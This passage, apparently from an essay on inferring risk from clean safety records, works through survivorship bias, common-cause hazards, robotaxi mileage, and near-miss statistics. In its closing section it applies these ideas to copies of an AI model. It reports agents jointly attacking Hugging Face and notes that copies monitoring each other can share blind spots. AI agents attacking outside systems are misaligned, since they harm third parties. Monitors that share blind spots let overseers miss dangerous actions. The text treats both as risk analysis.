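Robotaxis come close to meeting the condition about records. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company backed by Google's parent Alphabet, releases data files that include the miles its cars drove in each city with no human driver, and a list of crashes (Waymo, 2025). Each crash is listed with the identifier of a report to the federal road-safety regulator, so a crash stays on record even if the car is wrecked. Outsiders can also use the identifiers to check the list, but the mileage is Waymo's own count.

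Selection biases pooled data again when agents have different hazards. Suppose that 500 of the thousand agents have a hazard of 0.0005 and the other 500 a hazard of 0.005. Over 1,000 steps, about 693 of them die and the group completes about 493,000 steps in total, so the pooled hazard is 0.0014. But a new agent of unknown type faces an average hazard of 0.00275 on its first step, about twice as much. The high-hazard agents die early, so four fifths of the pooled steps come from the low-hazard ones. A company could avoid this bias by replacing each lost agent with another of the same type, or by using only the first few steps of every agent.

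Risk differs between places as well as between agents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four markets. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but in Austin they had more than human drivers. A pooled rate is weighted by miles, so it mostly reflects the cities where the cars drove most. The hierarchical model that van Binsbergen and colleagues applied to stock markets would put the estimate for Austin between the city's own record and the overall average.

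### Losses that strike together

Suppose a thousand vehicles run for 365 days and none is lost. If the vehicles' hazards are independent, the record contains 365,000 observations, one per vehicle-day, and the zero-failure bound is 3/365,000, or about 0.000008 per vehicle-day. A common-cause hazard, such as a faulty software update or a solar storm that disables satellite navigation, would strike every vehicle on the same day, so for that kind of hazard the record contains only 365 observations.

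| No loss in 365 days | Bound on an independent hazard, per vehicle-day | Bound on a common-cause hazard, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vehicle | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 vehicles | 0.000008 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 vehicles | 0.00000008 | 0.008 |

Adding vehicles doesn't change the figures in the right-hand column. A vehicle's total risk is roughly the sum of the two hazards, so after a quiet year the owner of a hundred thousand vehicles still can't rule out a daily risk of almost 1% for each one.

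Dividing deaths by exposure still gives the right hazard on average when losses come together, but hardly any fleet's own estimate is close to that average. Suppose the only hazard is a common cause with a rate of 0.001 per day. In a year, 69% of fleets lose nothing and 31% lose every vehicle. If the owners of the surviving fleets treated their vehicle-days as independent, they would calculate an upper bound of 0.000008 per day, about 1/120 of the true hazard.

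Survivorship bias then affects fleets instead of vehicles. If a hundred companies each ran such a fleet, the 69 that still had one at the end of the year would all have empty records. A regulator with the records of all hundred could count 31 lost fleets over about 30,600 fleet-days and recover the true rate of 0.001 per fleet-day. No regulator on Earth could do this for a hazard that would destroy every fleet and the regulator too.

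### How far a self-driving car has to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars were as safe as human drivers. American traffic then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. Strigini (2021) noted in a lecture that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. At the time of the lecture, Waymo claimed about 20 million miles.

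Waymo has now almost covered that distance. Its figures for five metropolitan areas add up to 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, 50 million more than Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer that caused any injury (841 fewer).

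Those figures imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 185 crashes with any injury where they would have had 1,026. A count as small as three is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%, assuming the human benchmark is exact. The headline figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they are not a direct answer to Kalra and Paddock's question. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of their target. The cars also drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts of the data cited by Quartz (2026), whereas the human death rate covers every kind of road.

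A regulator has to decide long before such a record exists. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to combine road tests with what the assessor already knew. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate, and few assessors could justify one. The conservative method needs only one or two beliefs the assessor can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the car.

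In their example, the designers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and before any road test the assessor is 90% confident that they have succeeded. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a death rate just above that of human drivers, because a car slightly worse than a human driver is hard to tell from a good one, whereas a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone early in the test.

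The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If p is the human death rate and ε the designers' target, n miles without a death multiply the odds by about

e^((p − ε)n)

The odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock required. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. No distance will support a claim that the car is better than the designers' target, because the assessor has no beliefs about how much better than the target a car might be.

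The conservative method needs many more miles once people have died. To show after 43 deaths that the death rate is at least 20% below that of human drivers, it needs 79 billion miles, while Kalra and Paddock's approach needs about 5 billion.

The reduction to 69 million miles is therefore valid only if the 90% confidence is justified, and that confidence did not come from road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, or from checking a simple backup system that can stop the car when the main software fails. Such confidence can be badly misplaced. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as systems that failed even though their makers had gone through thorough safety assessments.

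### Changed vehicles and growing fleets

A fatal crash usually leads to a redesign. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this could make the data on the crash obsolete. The fleet's record would then be of a car that is no longer on the road. The same problem arises when a company updates its software or moves into a new city.

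Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how much a car's driving record in one city counts towards showing that it is safe in another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles in the second city. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than it drove in the first.

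This happens because the assessor was 90% confident in advance that the car would meet its target in the first city, but knows only that the second is probably no worse. Beyond a certain point, more safe miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second city. A very long record without a death suggests that the first city is exceptionally safe for the car, which is no reason to trust the car elsewhere.

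Companies usually deal with the uncertainty by running a few vehicles first, then adding more if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast a fleet can grow while keeping the chance of an accident within a chosen limit. Suppose the designers are 92% confident that a vehicle has no fault that could cause an accident. After any period of operation without an accident, they can be at least 95% confident that five times as much further operation will also be accident-free, however dangerous a faulty vehicle might be.

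The fault that matters most for this guarantee has a 69% chance of causing no accident over the past period and a 16% chance of causing none over the next, longer one. A more frequent fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a rarer one would probably not cause one in the next period. After the accident-free period, the chance that the vehicle has such a fault is 5.7%, and the chance that the fault then causes an accident is 84%, so the chance of an accident from such a fault is 4.8%.

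If the designers' 92% is justified, the chance of an accident over the fleet's whole life is at most 8%, even when a risk of nearly 5% is accepted at every stage. With a constant hazard, accepting that risk repeatedly would make an accident almost certain in the end, but here the risk at every stage comes from the same doubt.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. When a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet's total operation rises with the square of the time. The total reaches six times its past value when the elapsed time is √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so a year without an accident supports only another 1.45 years. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which it can be confident drops at once to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls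 below 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles that seldom change and do well-understood work, such as trucks in a mine or driverless metro trains. For cars on public roads, it applies only to short periods between upgrades. Records of summer driving can't be used to predict safety in winter, and one test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will run. A single accident also removes all confidence, because the calculation starts from the possibility that the vehicle has no fault.

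### What a clean record can conceal

All these calculations treat each mile or trip as an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who has some doubt about that. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the uses might be correlated, a growing record without failures first raises the assessor's confidence and then lowers it.

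An assessor has to consider a system whose failures cluster completely, so that it either works every time or fails every time. For such a system, a million successes in a row are no more surprising than one. A good system that fails independently, on average once in 100,000 uses, has only a 37% chance of completing 100,000 uses without a failure, and one chance in 22,000 of completing a million. A long enough record without failures therefore fits the clustered system better. In practice, the tests may have been easier than real use, or the testers may not have noticed the failures.

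If the system is simple enough that it might have no faults at all, the assessor's confidence no longer falls as successful tests accumulate, but it levels off. If the assessor starts out 70% confident that the system is perfect and gives a 5% probability to clustering, no amount of successful testing will raise the guaranteed confidence above about 93%. A few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident than none would, because a failure followed by a success rules out complete clustering and shows that the testers do notice failures.

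Records also lose detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides from moment to moment whether to let a self-driving car carry out its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by not stepping in when there is, but the car's log may show only that the monitor failed.

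Not knowing the type of mistake makes no difference until there is a failure, but then it matters a great deal. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who takes the type of mistake into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. An assessor without that information would conclude that a thousandth as many are enough, even when using the conservative method.

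A low overall failure rate is compatible with one kind of failure being almost impossible. If that kind then occurs, it is strong evidence that the overall rate was never low. An assessor who can't rule out that one kind is almost impossible will never get back to 95%, however many correct decisions follow. When a log is incomplete, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. They use illustrative targets, do not translate decisions into crashes per mile, and treat all successes alike, so a narrow escape counts the same as an uneventful drive.

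### Estimating the hazard from near misses

Near misses are more common than losses, so they provide data sooner. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), like similar work, treats an accident as a two-stage event in which cars meet hazards on the road, some of which escalate. In the notation used for supervolcanoes, the chance of a loss per step is p = P(1 − q), where P is the chance per step of a dangerous event and q is the chance of surviving it.

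Suppose a robot has completed 10,000 runs with 20 near misses, and its designers know from crash tests that q is 0.9. The best estimate of P is 20/10,000 = 0.002, so the hazard is 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 per run.

That estimate applies to a robot reading its own history from the first run. A company that keeps only the logs of successful runs also has to correct for the missing losses, as with the drones in violent gusts. When q is 0.9, this correction raises the estimate by only about a tenth.

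Everything depends on q, and the robot's record is a poor source for it. The chance of surviving 20 dangerous events is q^20.

| Chance of surviving a dangerous event, q | Chance of surviving all 20 | Hazard per run if P is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

For every surviving robot, the value that fits its record best is q = 1, which would mean that dangerous events are harmless. This happens because the record cannot include a dangerous event that the robot did not survive. A company that has only the successful runs of many robots learns nothing about q, since any value fits equally well if the company adjusts P to match.

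A Bayesian robot does not conclude that it is invulnerable, but it learns little from its near misses. If it starts with uniform priors for P and q, then after 20 near misses in 10,000 runs it estimates q at 21/22 and the hazard at 0.000095. With two near misses the hazard estimate would have been 0.000075, and with none 0.00005. Ten times as many near misses raise the estimate by only about a quarter, because each one is also evidence that the robot survives such events.

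With a value of q from outside the record, the 20 near misses give an estimate twice as high. A fleet that also logs its losses can supply that value. If 2,000 dangerous events across the fleet include 200 losses, then q, the share survived, is 0.9. But a company with that many losses could estimate the risk by dividing losses by exposure, so near misses help most where a fleet is too new, or a city too small, to have many losses. At q = 0.9, there are nine near misses for every loss, so counting near misses cuts the typical error from chance to a third of what it would be from counting losses alone.

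### Where the chance of survival comes from

Since 1979, nuclear regulators in the United States have calculated this chance from models of the plant in their Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme takes incidents that ended safely and estimates the probability, 1 − q, that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. It treats an incident as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. Engineers can therefore learn about meltdowns from plants that have never had one, provided the model includes the ways a meltdown could happen.

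Something similar is possible for cars. If a monitor brakes the car and no crash follows, that does not show the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe studies that use the logs to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had carried on, including how other road users might have reacted. They warn that the result depends on the model used.

The chance of survival can also change while a company is measuring near misses. Developers of self-driving cars used to publish the number of times a human safety driver had to take over, which fell as the software improved. Zhao, Robu and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat this number as a measure of safety. As the software improves, the safety driver comes to trust it and may be slower to notice a mistake, so dangerous events become rarer but more likely to end in a crash. If dangerous events become half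 as common (P halves) and twice as likely to end in a crash (1 − q doubles), the hazard is unchanged but the number of near misses falls by at least half. A company judged by take-overs also has a reason to discourage them.

Counting near misses has a better record in aviation, where the law requires airlines to report severe incidents as well as accidents. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades these reporting schemes have operated. Aviation investigators use an incident mainly to find and remove its cause, which does not require a value for q.

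People often take a near miss as a sign of safety. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck about as highly as the manager of one that had simply succeeded. Participants who learned of earlier near misses also chose riskier options than those who did not.

Surviving a dangerous event should reassure only someone who already knows P, how often such events happen, because survival is then favorable evidence about q alone. For someone who already knows q, the same event is evidence that P is higher than it seemed. The robot that knew neither raised its estimate of the hazard after each near miss, by a smaller amount each time. A person who feels safer after a narrow escape is therefore acting as if they already knew how often such events happen, which is seldom true of someone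 the event surprised.

### Many copies of one model

When a company runs thousands of copies of one AI model, every copy in the fleet has the same faults. Cars that run the same software are similar. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making self-driving software easier to verify, mentions Tesla owners who posted videos of their own cars repeating mistakes that had led to fatal accidents. One crash had revealed a fault that other owners could reproduce on demand. This is Stambaugh's case of assets with the same true average, where one asset's failure is strong evidence about the others.

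When copies of a model share faults, a clean record is less informative, though a single failure is more so. Suppose a thousand copies each complete a thousand tasks for one customer without a disaster. If the tasks were independent, the zero-failure bound on the risk per task would be 3 in a million. But if the danger depends on how the model behaves with that customer's software, every task has tested the same combination, and the million successes are almost no evidence about the next customer. If the model had worked for 20 customers without a disaster, the bound on the share of customers whose systems would trigger the fault would be 14%, however many tasks each of them set.

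The same reasoning applies when one copy checks another. If each copy overlooks 1 in 100 dangerous actions, two copies that fail independently would both overlook 1 in 10,000. If they overlook the same actions, both would still miss 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues make a related point about cars, that nobody can estimate how well a safety monitor works without considering the particular car it monitors.

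Copies can also affect each other's behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single attack on the company Hugging Face. For estimating how often such attacks happen, those 700 cases are much closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

An update gives every copy the same change at once. If it introduces a fault, the old version's record contains no trace of it, and the new version's record won't either until something triggers the fault. A developer can limit the damage by giving the update to a small share of the copies first, as with a growing fleet of vehicles. This works for faults that ordinary use triggers within the trial period. A fault triggered only by a rare condition, such as a particular date or a change in a service that all the copies use, can go undetected in the trial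 and then appear in every copy on the same day.
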